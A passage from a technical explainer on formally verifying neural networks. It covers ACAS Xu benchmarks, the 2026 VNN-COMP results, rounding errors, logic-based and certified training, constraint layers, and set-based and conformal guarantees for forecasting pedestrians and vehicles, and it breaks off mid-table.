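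They then checked ten properties. The first, the property about distant traffic quoted earlier, limits the score for "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in a total of about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. A network's 300 ReLUs can be active or inactive in more than 10⁹⁰ combinations, but Reluplex needed only about 1.5 million splits for all 41 networks together.

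The second property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice for a distant intruder, failed on 35 networks. The researchers decided this was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the fault was in the specification. The eighth property also failed, but its counterexample showed a real disagreement with the original table, and Katz and colleagues said retraining would address it.

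They also checked local robustness at five inputs of one network. At the hardest input, a proof took 6 seconds for input changes of up to 0.01 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1. A larger region leaves more ReLUs undecided, so the proof needs more splits.

ACAS Xu is still part of the yearly verification competition, with properties 1 to 4 checked on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. That makes 186 instances. In 2026 each had a limit of 116 seconds, and three tools solved all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The last six properties allow a direct comparison between Reluplex and one of the three tools, PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List:

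| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | proved in 5.4 hours | proved in 3.2 seconds |
| 6 | proved in 50 hours | proved in 10.3 seconds |
| 7 | ran out of time | violated, 1.8 seconds |
| 8 | violated, 11 hours | violated, 1.4 seconds |
| 9 | proved in 28 hours | proved in 2.1 seconds |
| 10 | proved in 5.5 hours | proved in 1.6 seconds |

Property 7, which Reluplex could not settle, is that the network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. It turned out to be false. Faster hardware explains only part of the improvement since Reluplex, because the tool nnenum, which uses no GPU, proved property 6 in 36 seconds.

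### The 2026 competition

The neural network verification competition VNN-COMP began in 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN came first of seven ranked tools that year, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 3,618 instances on 553 networks. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost.

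The regular track contained the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, and the extended track contained the other six. On each benchmark the best tool gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points in the regular track and all 600 in the extended one. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track.

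The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters | 4 thousand | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance | 13 thousand | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Bearing life | 60–262 thousand | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Power grids | 4–680 thousand | 62 | 6 | 1 |
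| Database and video systems | 33 thousand–37 million | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68–76 thousand | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN handled the largest network easily, partly because some of its instances change only one pixel. The vision transformers are nearly two thousand times smaller but contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. No tool proved any instance on the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1.

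A property counts as "solved" even when it is shown to be false, so the term doesn't mean that the network did well. More than half of the sentence filters' boxes contained a point that the filter put in the wrong class. In the monotonicity benchmark on collision-avoidance networks, all 50 properties were false.

Another benchmark uses robust image classifiers chosen because verifying them takes a lot of computation. α,β-CROWN had failed to finish within 1,000 seconds on 5% of 60,000 checks of these classifiers, and on 14% of the checks of one classifier. The competition used 60 of the checks, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to finish. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60.

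SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives some idea of how much case splitting contributes. It searches for a counterexample and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. It solved 46% of the regular instances, but on collision avoidance it proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

Vibecheck came second, with 2,278.6 points in the regular track. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. It combines most of the techniques described above. Stony Brook's older tool, nnenum, finished eleventh. Vibecheck also had no wrong results, which is reassuring for a verifier that a language model largely wrote, but this is evidence from testing and doesn't prove the tool sound.

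The scores don't fully show which tools are sound, because a "proved" verdict earns points unless another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox samples the network's outputs, and its developer calls its "proved" verdicts unsound, yet it received full points for 115 of them on collision avoidance. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's creators had removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample, so a false proof there would probably go unnoticed. ACT also had ten results marked wrong on other benchmarks, so there is some reason to doubt its perfect score on this one.

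One benchmark addresses this problem by hiding counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. α,β-CROWN's only wrong result came on this benchmark, which the tool's own team had proposed. The organisers also count missing or invalid counterexamples as wrong results, so readers can't tell from a tool's total how many false proofs it produced. The organisers eventually want to require tools to submit proofs that others can check.

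### Rounding errors

A property that has been correctly proved for a network can still fail in the program that people run, because the program rounds its results. Suppose part of a network computes f(x) = (x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴, a sum like the one in the first section. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic can prove that f(x) ≥ 0.9 for every x from 0.9 to 1, but in single precision the program returns 0 for all of these inputs.

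Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, and their rounding errors are usually tiny. If the limit is 1.5 and the proof shows that y ≤ 1, errors that small won't push y past the limit. Rounding errors are more likely to invalidate a proof when the proved bound only just meets the limit, as it does in many hard instances.

The verifier's arithmetic is a separate source of error. Reluplex used rounded numbers because exact fractions were at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations when the error exceeded one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this doesn't guarantee soundness. A more reliable method is to always round lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers promise floating-point soundness on ordinary processors, but not on GPUs, which most of the 2026 tools used. In *Floating-Point Neural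 Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) examine the use of general software verifiers on the network's code. These can analyze the rounded arithmetic that the code performs.

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it met the constraints within a small tolerance. Two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because one tool might prove the exact property while another found an input that violated only the relaxed version. In 2026 the input had to satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers ran the network on it with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program, to check the output.

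Suppose again that the property is y ≤ 1.5. An input that gives 1.50001 is a valid counterexample, and any tool that reported a proof receives the 150-point penalty. An input that gives 1.49995 doesn't violate the property, but it comes within the permitted 0.0001 of doing so. The tool that found it therefore gets full points, but a tool that reported a proof isn't penalized because of it.

Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. ONNX Runtime rounds too, so it can produce a violation that doesn't exist in exact arithmetic, and a tool can lose points for a mathematically correct proof. That penalty is reasonable for a user who runs the network in ONNX Runtime. With other hardware or a different order of additions, the output for the same borderline input might fall on the other side of the limit.

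## Can a property be trained or built into a model?

If a verifier shows that a network violates a property, someone has to change the network, and more training data may not help. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to steer a gliding drone along a straight line. The network's typical error was 3% of its output range, yet it broke one of the four rules they set for it on every input they tried.

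Engineers can train a model towards a property by adding a penalty for violations to the training objective, or by training on a proven bound on the network's worst behaviour. They can also build the property in by choosing a network structure that satisfies it whatever the weights are. Only this last method guarantees the property without a proof about the trained weights.

### Penalties made from logic

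Suppose a network reads a car's speed and returns a braking force between 0 and 1. The rule is "if speed exceeds 30, brake at least 0.5". Training improves a network in small steps, so it needs a number that gets smaller as the network gets closer to obeying the rule. For speeds above 30, a suitable number is:

max(0, 0.5 − brake)

A braking force of 0.3 costs 0.2, and anything from 0.5 upwards costs nothing. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) uses the name "differentiable logic" for a system that translates whole logical formulas into numbers like this. An early one comes from Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*. If L(A) is the penalty for statement A, their main rules are:

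| Statement | Penalty |
|---|---|
| t ≤ t′ | max(t − t′, 0) |
| A and B | L(A) + L(B) |
| A or B | L(A) · L(B) |
| A implies B | the penalty for "not A, or B" |

The sum is zero only if both penalties are zero, and the product is zero if either one is. DL2 has no separate penalty for "not". It rewrites the statement instead, so "not (speed > 30)" becomes "speed ≤ 30". The complete braking rule then has the penalty:

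max(0, speed − 30) · max(0, 0.5 − brake)

At speed 40 and braking force 0.3, this is 10 × 0.2 = 2. At speed 31 the same weak braking costs only 0.2, because the penalty mixes the size of the violation with the distance from the condition's limit. Mixing input and output terms also makes it harder to search for violations, since the search tends to work on whichever term is larger. Fischer and colleagues therefore take simple input conditions out of the formula and use them as the region to search. Flinkow and colleagues do the same in the training objective, which brings back the first penalty, max(0, 0.5 − brake). Training then minimises:

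average over the data of [ prediction error + λ · (largest penalty in the region) ]

The number λ sets how much the rule matters relative to the data. At each step, the training algorithm uses gradients to search the region for an input with a high penalty, then adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty at that input.

In DL2, a penalty of zero means that the rule holds, but only at the input where someone computed it. Training visits finitely many inputs, and violations can lie between them. For example, take this network:

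brake(s) = 0.6 − 0.4·[ReLU(s − 44) − 2·ReLU(s − 45) + ReLU(s − 46)]

The model brakes with force 0.6 at every speed except between 44 and 46, and at 45 it brakes with only 0.2. A gradient search that starts at 40 has no direction to follow because the function is flat there. With one input, a finer search would soon find the dip, but that isn't practical with hundreds of inputs.

The drone experiment shows the effect of such penalties. The controller moves the drone's centre of mass, and its output ranges from 0.181 to 0.193. The table gives the share of test cases in which the controller obeyed each rule, first on random inputs and then on inputs chosen by a search for violations. The last column gives the typical error after DL2 training as a share of the output range.

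| Rule | Ordinary: random | Ordinary: attacked | DL2: random | DL2: attacked | DL2: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line: pitch down | 97% | 34% | 100% | 98% | 6% |
| Near the line, at a good angle: intermediate output | 23% | 0% | 100% | 95% | 9% |
| Just above the line, diving fast: pitch up | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95% | 10% |
| Near the line: output changes slowly | 58% | 0% | 100% | 72% | 15% |

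Every DL2 controller passed on all the random inputs but failed some of the attacks. The error also rose from 3% to between 6% and 15%. Some of that increase may be unavoidable, because the data may contain steering that breaks the rules. Fuzzy logics, which use truth values between 0 and 1, did slightly worse than DL2 on the third rule (92%) and much better on the fourth (94%, with an error of 18%). All the percentages are multiples of 1/64, so the test probably used 64 points, in which case a gap of three percentage points is a difference of only two test points.

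Flinkow and colleagues tested these controllers with attacks only. In a later comparison, *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) also used a verifier, but only on image tasks. They trained classifiers of clothing pictures to obey the rule that, for a piece of clothing, no type of shoe may score higher than the right label, and vice versa. When they trained with DL2, attacks failed on 99.8% of the test pictures. On a random sample, the verifier proved the rule for only 31%, found counterexamples for about 32%, and ran out of time on the rest. For robustness on handwritten digits, a classifier trained with one fuzzy logic resisted 95% of the attacks, but the verifier found counterexamples for more than 99% of the digits it checked.

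One likely reason is that DL2's penalty is zero wherever the rule holds, so a search that tries to increase the penalty has no slope to follow towards a nearby violation. The new logic, QLL, drops the cut-off at zero and uses 0.5 − brake itself, which keeps falling as the braking gets stronger. This rewards the network for a safety margin, which also helps a verifier whose bounds are loose. On the clothing rule, QLL raised the proved share from 31% to 87%, while accuracy fell from 86.9% to 85.2%. The clearest evidence comes from a rule with a single comparison and no "and" or "or", where the proved share rose from 24% to 93%. On that rule, the logics differ mainly in whether they allow values below zero.

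However, a good QLL score doesn't prove that the rule holds even at the input where it was computed. QLL replaces "or" with a smooth version of the minimum:

−(1/p) · log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb))

When p = 5 and both alternatives fail by 0.1, the formula gives about −0.04, which would normally mean "satisfied". Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound linking the loss to satisfaction of the original rule.

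Every such logic involves some compromise, because a theorem rules out an "and" with all three of these features: repeating a statement changes nothing, the grouping of statements doesn't matter, and an improvement in either part always improves the whole. DL2 uses a sum, which lacks the first feature, so writing a rule twice doubles its weight. Using a maximum instead loses the third, so training only works on the worst violation. The same approach extends to rules about the order of events. The system in *Time to Reason* (2026) gives a temporal-logic formula a fuzzy truth value over a whole sequence and trains the network on that value.

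### Training on a proven bound

Certified training replaces the attack with a proof. The true worst loss in a region lies between two numbers that a computer can find:

loss at the worst input found ≤ true worst loss ≤ loss computed from proven bounds

Training on attacks lowers the worst loss those attacks find, while certified training lowers a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss. This bound usually comes from interval bound propagation, which is differentiable, so ordinary training methods can reduce it. The bounds in α,β-CROWN are also differentiable, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) suggests using them to train controllers that are easier to verify.

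In the braking example, suppose the computed lower bound on the force is b for all speeds from 30 to 60. The certified loss is then max(0, 0.5 − b). If it reaches zero, the rule is proved for that whole range with the current weights. For an image classifier, the proof covers only regions around the training pictures, so a verifier still has to check each new picture.

The later check is easier because the training favours networks for which rough bounds are accurate. Intervals were loose in the earlier two-ReLU example because they allowed both ReLUs to be large at once, which no input could cause. Training on interval bounds penalises such combinations. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) also found that networks trained this way have fewer active neurons. Surprisingly, training on tighter bounds often produces worse networks. The usual explanation, reported in *CTBENCH*, is that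 tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and so harder to minimise.

The main cost is accuracy. Mao and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. An ordinary network got 91.3% right. The table compares training on attacks with MTL-IBP, a leading certified method, for two limits on how much each colour value may change:

| Training | Largest change | Correct on unchanged pictures | Withstood attacks | Proved robust |
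|---|---|---|---|---|
| On attacks | 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| On attacks | 8/255 | 78.7% | 35.9% | about 0% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |

"About 0%" means that the verifier proved none of the first ten pictures robust, with up to 1,000 seconds for each. Those networks may be robust on many pictures, but nobody can prove it with a reasonable amount of computation. At the larger limit, the two methods withstood attacks equally well, so the user gives up 24 percentage points of ordinary accuracy to get the proofs. The loss of accuracy depends on the task. On handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.1, MTL-IBP classified 99.2% correctly, against 99.5% for ordinary training, and the verifier proved 98.4% robust.

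MTL-IBP adds the attack loss and the bound loss with adjustable weights. The sum is not a true upper bound, so a low value doesn't prove the property, and a verifier must still check the network. The weights let the user trade accuracy against how much can be proved, so comparing methods at a single setting is misleading. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* compares them over the whole range of trade-offs. It found that no method was best everywhere and that recent progress was smaller than the original papers claimed.

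### A controller trained for verification

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify controllers together with the systems they steer. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes a navigation task designed to test whether training can make verification easier. A simulated robot starts near the point (3, 3), must avoid a square obstacle, and must be inside a goal region around (0, 0) after six seconds. The task uses two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, that choose an action every 0.2 seconds. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards, and the other with a version that trains on whole sets of states.

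Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this works. It extends a method for ordinary supervised learning from *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024). Around each observed state, the algorithm builds the set of all states within a distance ε. It passes the set through the policy and gets a set that contains every action the policy could choose. In the simpler of the two versions, training then increases:

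expected reward at the centre − (η/ε) · ln(width of the action set)

The number η sets how much narrowness counts. A narrow action set means that small errors in the observed state hardly change the action, so the robot's possible paths stay close together over its 30 decisions. The competition's four tools compute a set that contains all these paths, and they gave these results:

| Tool | Standard controller | Set-trained controller |
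|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | could not verify | 8 s |
| immrax | no result listed | 33 s |

CROWN-Reach had to split the starting region into 640 pieces for the standard controller but only 25 for the set-trained one. The immrax result is for a simplified version in which the controller reacts continuously. Two tools also verified the standard controller, so both controllers are safe on this task and differ in how easily this can be proved. The training method and CORA both come from the Technical University of Munich, but the set-trained controller was also easier to verify with the other tools, which come from elsewhere. The speed-ups, about 180-fold for CORA and 6-fold for CROWN-Reach, are for one pair of controllers on one task and may not carry over to others.

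Wendl and colleagues' own experiments also support this. On their control tasks, tools could verify set-trained policies for up to nine times larger errors in the observed state. Policies trained on attacks withstood those attacks, but their proven worst-case performance was no better than that of standard policies. Set-based training took nearly twice as long as standard training on the navigation task, and about five times as long in the more elaborate version. It also made policies more cautious, and a simulated quadrotor reached its target height later.

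A proof is still necessary after training, as Wendl and colleagues stress. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) likewise uses training to produce a candidate controller and a separate test to determine whether it gets a guarantee. In the competition, three tools found violations by a double-pendulum controller named "more robust", while two of them verified the "less robust" one. The comparison isn't fair, because the "more robust" controller had to stay within tighter limits, but it shows that a controller's name doesn't establish that it meets its specification.

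### Building the property in

Some properties need no analysis of the weights. Both navigation controllers end with the function tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1, so neither can ever issue a command outside that range. Clipping does the same for the braking rule:

output = max(brake, 0.5) if speed > 30, and brake otherwise

The rule now holds before, during and after training, including any retraining. But clipping can hinder learning. If the network's own value rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the output stays at 0.5, so training gets no signal that the change was an improvement. Clipping can also make the output jump from the network's own value, say 0.1, to 0.5 as the car passes speed 30. A designer can avoid the jump by raising the minimum gradually, starting at speed 28, for example.

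When a rule ties several outputs together, a final layer can project them onto the allowed values, which means replacing them with the nearest combination that obeys the rule. Suppose two generators must together supply 100 megawatts and the network outputs 60 and 30. Projection adds half the missing power to each, giving 65 and 35. If the right answer was 70 and 30, the distance from it falls from 10 to about 7. Building in a rule this way need not reduce accuracy, because projection never moves a prediction further from the right answer if the allowed set contains that answer and is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

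The solutions to the full equations for alternating current don't form a convex set, so finding the nearest one can itself be hard. Flinkow and colleagues list newer layers for such cases, including the Disjunctive Refinement Layer, which can handle allowed regions made of separate pieces. Fischer and colleagues cite a 2017 result that hard constraints had no empirical advantage over penalties. That is a reason to use penalties when good average behaviour is enough, but not when the rule must hold every time.

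Monotonicity is a relation between two outputs, so clipping each one separately can't enforce it. It needs a special architecture, such as the earlier network with non-negative weights. A designer can write each weight as e^v, which is always positive, and train v without constraints. The network is then monotone by design, so the slow check described earlier is unnecessary.

Requiring non-negative weights limits the functions a network can represent. With ReLUs, the output can rise more and more steeply as an input grows, but it can never level off. A bearing-life estimate made by subtracting such an output from a constant would have to fall faster and faster as vibration rises, even if the first increases in vibration shorten a real bearing's life the most. Activation functions that flatten out, such as the S-shaped sigmoid, remove this restriction. Readings with no known direction of effect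 can first go through an ordinary network.

Clipping and projection work only if the designer can calculate the allowed outputs from the input. For the rule "if the picture shows a stop sign, answer 'stop sign'", the designer would need a formula that recognises stop signs, which is what the network was meant to do. Rules can also conflict. If a second rule limits braking to 0.3 when another car is close behind, then at speed 40 with a car close behind, no braking value satisfies both rules. No constraint on the braking force alone can guarantee that the car never hits the one in front, because a collision also depends on the road, the distance and the other driver's actions.

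## How can a forecast of what other agents will do carry a guarantee?

A car that plans its next few seconds has to allow for what the people around it will do in that time. Nobody can calculate a pedestrian's exact path, so a guarantee has to be about a region. Engineers can derive the region from physical limits and traffic rules, without a learned forecast. If they use a learned predictor, they can prove that small errors in its input won't push the forecast out of a region. They can also use its past errors to draw a region that contains the real path with a chosen probability.

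### Every position that others could reach

In *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, Althoff and Magdici point out that a probability distribution over other cars' positions gives the risk of a collision but can't prove that a manoeuvre is collision-free. Their alternative, set-based prediction, computes each road user's reachable set, meaning all the states it could be in at a given time.

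Suppose the car ahead is driving at 10 metres per second and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². After one second it will have travelled between 6 and 11.5 metres. After two seconds it may have stopped at 6.25 metres or reached 26, so the stretch of road it might occupy has grown from 5.5 metres to almost 20.

Traffic rules shrink the set of positions that another car could occupy. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) applies the method to a road with a no-passing sign. It first computes the space the other car could occupy, then removes any position that breaks the rules or that the car can reach only by breaking them. For example, a place in front of a slow lorry may be legal in itself, but the method removes it if the car can get there only through the opposite lane.

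Koschi, Pek and colleagues extended set-based prediction to pedestrians. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) adds road users the car can't see, such as someone who might be standing behind a parked van.

In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), the car's planner produces a fail-safe trajectory, such as braking to a stop, along with each intended one. Only the fail-safe trajectory has to stay clear of every position that others could reach. The car follows its intended trajectory as long as it has a fail-safe one that passed this check. If it can't find a new fail-safe trajectory, it carries out the last one that passed. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* adds such checks to existing planners and calls the resulting property "legal safety", which means that the car never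 causes an accident, whatever the others do within the traffic rules.

This guarantee does not cover a driver who runs a red light. CommonRoad's set-based prediction tool, *SPOT*, stops assuming that a road user will obey the law once it detects a violation. That road user's reachable set then grows, which leaves the car less room. This helps if the violation comes early, but if a driver swerves across the centre line half a second before impact, the car may have no safe path left.

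Planning around all reachable sets also makes a car cautious. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) argues that this caution is more than necessary, because the car will soon see whether the other driver brakes and can respond then, unless it loses its sensors after making a plan. Planning around reachable sets also ignores what people usually do, which a learned predictor is good at capturing.

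### Certifying the forecasting network

A trajectory predictor takes a few seconds of someone's past positions and forecasts the next few seconds. The positions come from cameras and tracking software, so they are always slightly wrong, and an attacker might make them worse. The natural property to check is therefore local robustness, which means that small changes to a given set of past positions change the forecast only slightly.

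*TrajPAC* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) defines two kinds of robustness to errors in observed tracks. Its networks use 3.2 seconds of the tracks of a pedestrian and any neighbours to forecast the pedestrian's next 4.8 seconds. Each coordinate in these tracks may be wrong by up to 3 centimetres. "Label robustness" requires the forecast to stay within 1 metre of the path the pedestrian actually took. "Pure robustness" requires it to stay within half a metre of some forecast that the network could have made from the unaltered tracks.

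Both limits are lenient. They apply to the average distance over 12 time steps, so a forecast that is perfect for eight steps and 3 metres off for the last four still meets the 1-metre limit. The networks also produce several possible futures, and the experiments counted only the best of 20, which a planner on the road can't identify in advance.

These networks are too large for the verifiers described earlier, so TrajPAC treats them as black boxes. It draws random perturbed tracks, measures how far each forecast is from the reference path, and fits a linear function to these distances. It also finds the smallest margin λ that covers the gap between the function and every sample. If the function's maximum plus λ is below the limit, TrajPAC reports the network as robust. For T observed positions and N neighbours, the number of samples has to be at least:

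(2/ε) · (ln(1/η) + 2T(N + 1) + 1)

With T = 8, five neighbours and ε = η = 0.01, this comes to about 20,300. One can then be 99% confident that the distance falls outside the margin for at most 1% of random perturbations. Violations may still exist, and an attacker would look for them. Zhang and colleagues attacked two of their four networks and found no violation where TrajPAC had reported robustness.

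On one track, the bound on the average error was 0.98 metres for a network called MemoNet, which just meets the limit, and 1.76 metres for another called Trajectron++. The two were about equally accurate on tracks from that scene when the input was unaltered, so we can't tell from accuracy which network is more robust.

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, changed the predictor to make it easier to certify. Their method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to the observed track 100 times, makes a forecast from each noisy copy, and takes the median of each coordinate. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and an error of total size R shifts the true input. The cloud of noisy copies shifts by the same amount and still largely overlaps the old cloud, so the median can't move far. It stays between two percentiles of the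 original forecasts:

q(Φ(−R/σ)) ≤ median after the shift ≤ q(Φ(R/σ))

Here q(p) is the value that a share p of the forecasts fall below, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If R = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, the median stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles. Bahari and colleagues used R = 0.1 metres for the whole track, which allows an error of about 3 centimetres in each of its nine positions. They gave these results for three networks:

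| Network | Final error, original | Final error, smoothed | Certified worst final error | Collisions, smoothed | Certified collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 10.6% | 57% |

A "collision" here means that the forecast path runs into a neighbour's real path. The certified figure counts every case where a neighbour is anywhere inside the certified region. Smoothing reduces accuracy only a little and takes less than a tenth of a second, but the regions are so wide that about half of them contain another person. The formula also assumes exact percentiles, while the ones used are estimated from 100 samples. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) likewise found that smoothing reduces errors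 under attack with little loss of accuracy, though it measured this without certifying it.

The newest certificate comes from Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*. They count how often the forecast from a noisy track stays within a distance s of the true future path. If p is a lower confidence bound on that share, and p is above one half, the certified radius is:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

This method can cover all of a network's possible futures, while Bahari and colleagues' method covers only the best one. For one pedestrian outside a hotel, with s = 2 metres, two of four networks got a certified radius of 0.73 metres, the largest possible with the chosen noise and 1,000 samples. The other two got no certificate until s was 3 metres. The calculation needs the true future path, so engineers can use it to evaluate a predictor on recorded data, but a car can't compute the radius for a pedestrian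 who is about to cross.

All these certificates concern errors in the input. But a forecast can be wrong even if the camera recorded every past position perfectly, because a pedestrian may suddenly turn around.

### A region from past errors

Conformal prediction, a form of the statistical calibration described in the first section, covers the real path. It needs only a set of past cases, called calibration cases, that nobody used to train the predictor. The method has three steps:

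1. For each of n calibration cases, compute a score that measures how wrong the forecast was, such as the distance in metres between the forecast and the real position.
2. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the radius r, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure.
3. For a new case, draw a circle of radius r around the forecast.

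The real position then lies in the circle with probability at least 1 − δ. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the full proof, which uses the ranks of the scores. If the cases are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, every order of the n old scores and the new case's score is equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is therefore among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1).

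The new score is among the k smallest of all n + 1 exactly when it is no larger than the k-th smallest old score. If it were larger, at least k old scores would be below it, and its rank would be k + 1 or more. So:

P(new score ≤ r) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − δ

Ties can only raise this probability. The argument doesn't depend on the predictor's design or the shape of the error distribution, so a bad predictor still produces a valid region, though a large one.

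With 99 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the radius is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.8 metres and the car has to stay at least 1 metre from the pedestrian, the planner keeps the car at least 1.8 metres from the forecast position. The car is then at least 1 metre from the pedestrian whenever the pedestrian is within 0.8 metres of the forecast position.

A plan usually covers several time steps. The simplest extension is a union bound, which uses the fact that the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances. For ten steps and a total of δ = 0.05, each step gets 0.005. But k can't exceed n, because there is no 100th smallest error among 99. This requires:

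n ≥ (1 − δ)/δ

For δ = 0.005, that is 199 runs, and even then the radius at each step is the largest error observed at that step. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that such bounds become too conservative to be useful as the number of steps grows.

A better way is to give each run a single score, the largest error at any of its ten steps. The 95th smallest of 99 such scores is a radius that holds for all ten steps at once with probability 95%. But the first step, which is easy to forecast, gets the same radius as the last. Engineers can correct this by weighting the errors before taking the largest, provided they choose the weights using separate data.

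### From distances to temporal logic

The score can be any number, so the method also works for statements in temporal logic. As with the training penalties made from logic, a number takes the place of "true" and "false". Here it is a margin, positive when a run satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. For a run with distances d₁, d₂, … to a pedestrian and g₁, g₂, … to a goal, two examples are:

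always (d ≥ 2): the smallest value of dₜ − 2
eventually (g ≤ 1): the largest value of 1 − gₜ

"And" takes the smaller of two margins and "or" takes the larger, which is enough to build up longer formulas.

The score is now the predicted margin minus the true margin, which is how much the forecast overestimated safety. Suppose the 95th smallest of 99 scores is 0.8 metres, and in a new case the pedestrian's closest predicted distance is 3.1 metres. The predicted margin for the first formula is 1.1 metres, so with probability 95% the true margin is at least 0.3 metres and the run satisfies the rule.

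A monitor that reports "safe" whenever the predicted margin exceeds 0.8 is wrong in at most 5% of all runs, but it can be wrong in a much higher share of the runs it reports as safe. If it reports only one run in ten as safe, up to half of those reports could be wrong.

### What the 95% covers

The probability in the guarantee is an average over both new cases and draws of the calibration set. An engineer has only one calibration set, and its true coverage may be below that average. Lindemann and colleagues give the distribution of the true coverage for continuous scores. With δ = 0.05, the true coverage averages 95%, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points for 99 calibration runs and 0.7 for 999. Engineers who want more certainty can choose a slightly larger radius, which gives 95% coverage with a stated confidence over the draw of the calibration set.

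Even with more calibration data, the guarantee is still an average over people. Suppose nine pedestrians in ten are adults, and the circle contains 99% of the adults but only 59% of the children. The total is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%, so the guarantee holds even though the car is wrong about two children in five. Calibrating separately on children would fix this example if the car can recognise children and there are enough recorded cases. But the new guarantee would be an average over all children, and the forecast could fail more often for those who run. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 95% in every individual situation.

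### When people react to the car

The rank argument requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones. The planner's own actions can violate this condition and undermine the guarantee, even if nothing else about the street changes. Suppose engineers record pedestrians around a fast-moving car, then use the forecast errors to make it drive more cautiously. Pedestrians may start to step out in front of it, and the old errors then come from a different kind of encounter. Recording new errors gives a new radius, which changes the driving again.

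In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) repeat the cycle until the radius settles. They record 250 runs with the current radius, compute a new radius, move most of the way towards it, and start again. If a change in the radius always causes a smaller change in the next one, the process converges to a radius that matches the behaviour it produces. The conformal guarantee applies at that radius, but not before the process converges. They tested this on simulated vehicles that avoid each other. The table gives the share of positions outside the predicted regions, and the share of runs in which the vehicle reached its goal in time without a collision.

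| Method | Outside, two vehicles (target 15%) | Success | Outside, three vehicles (target 10%) | Success |
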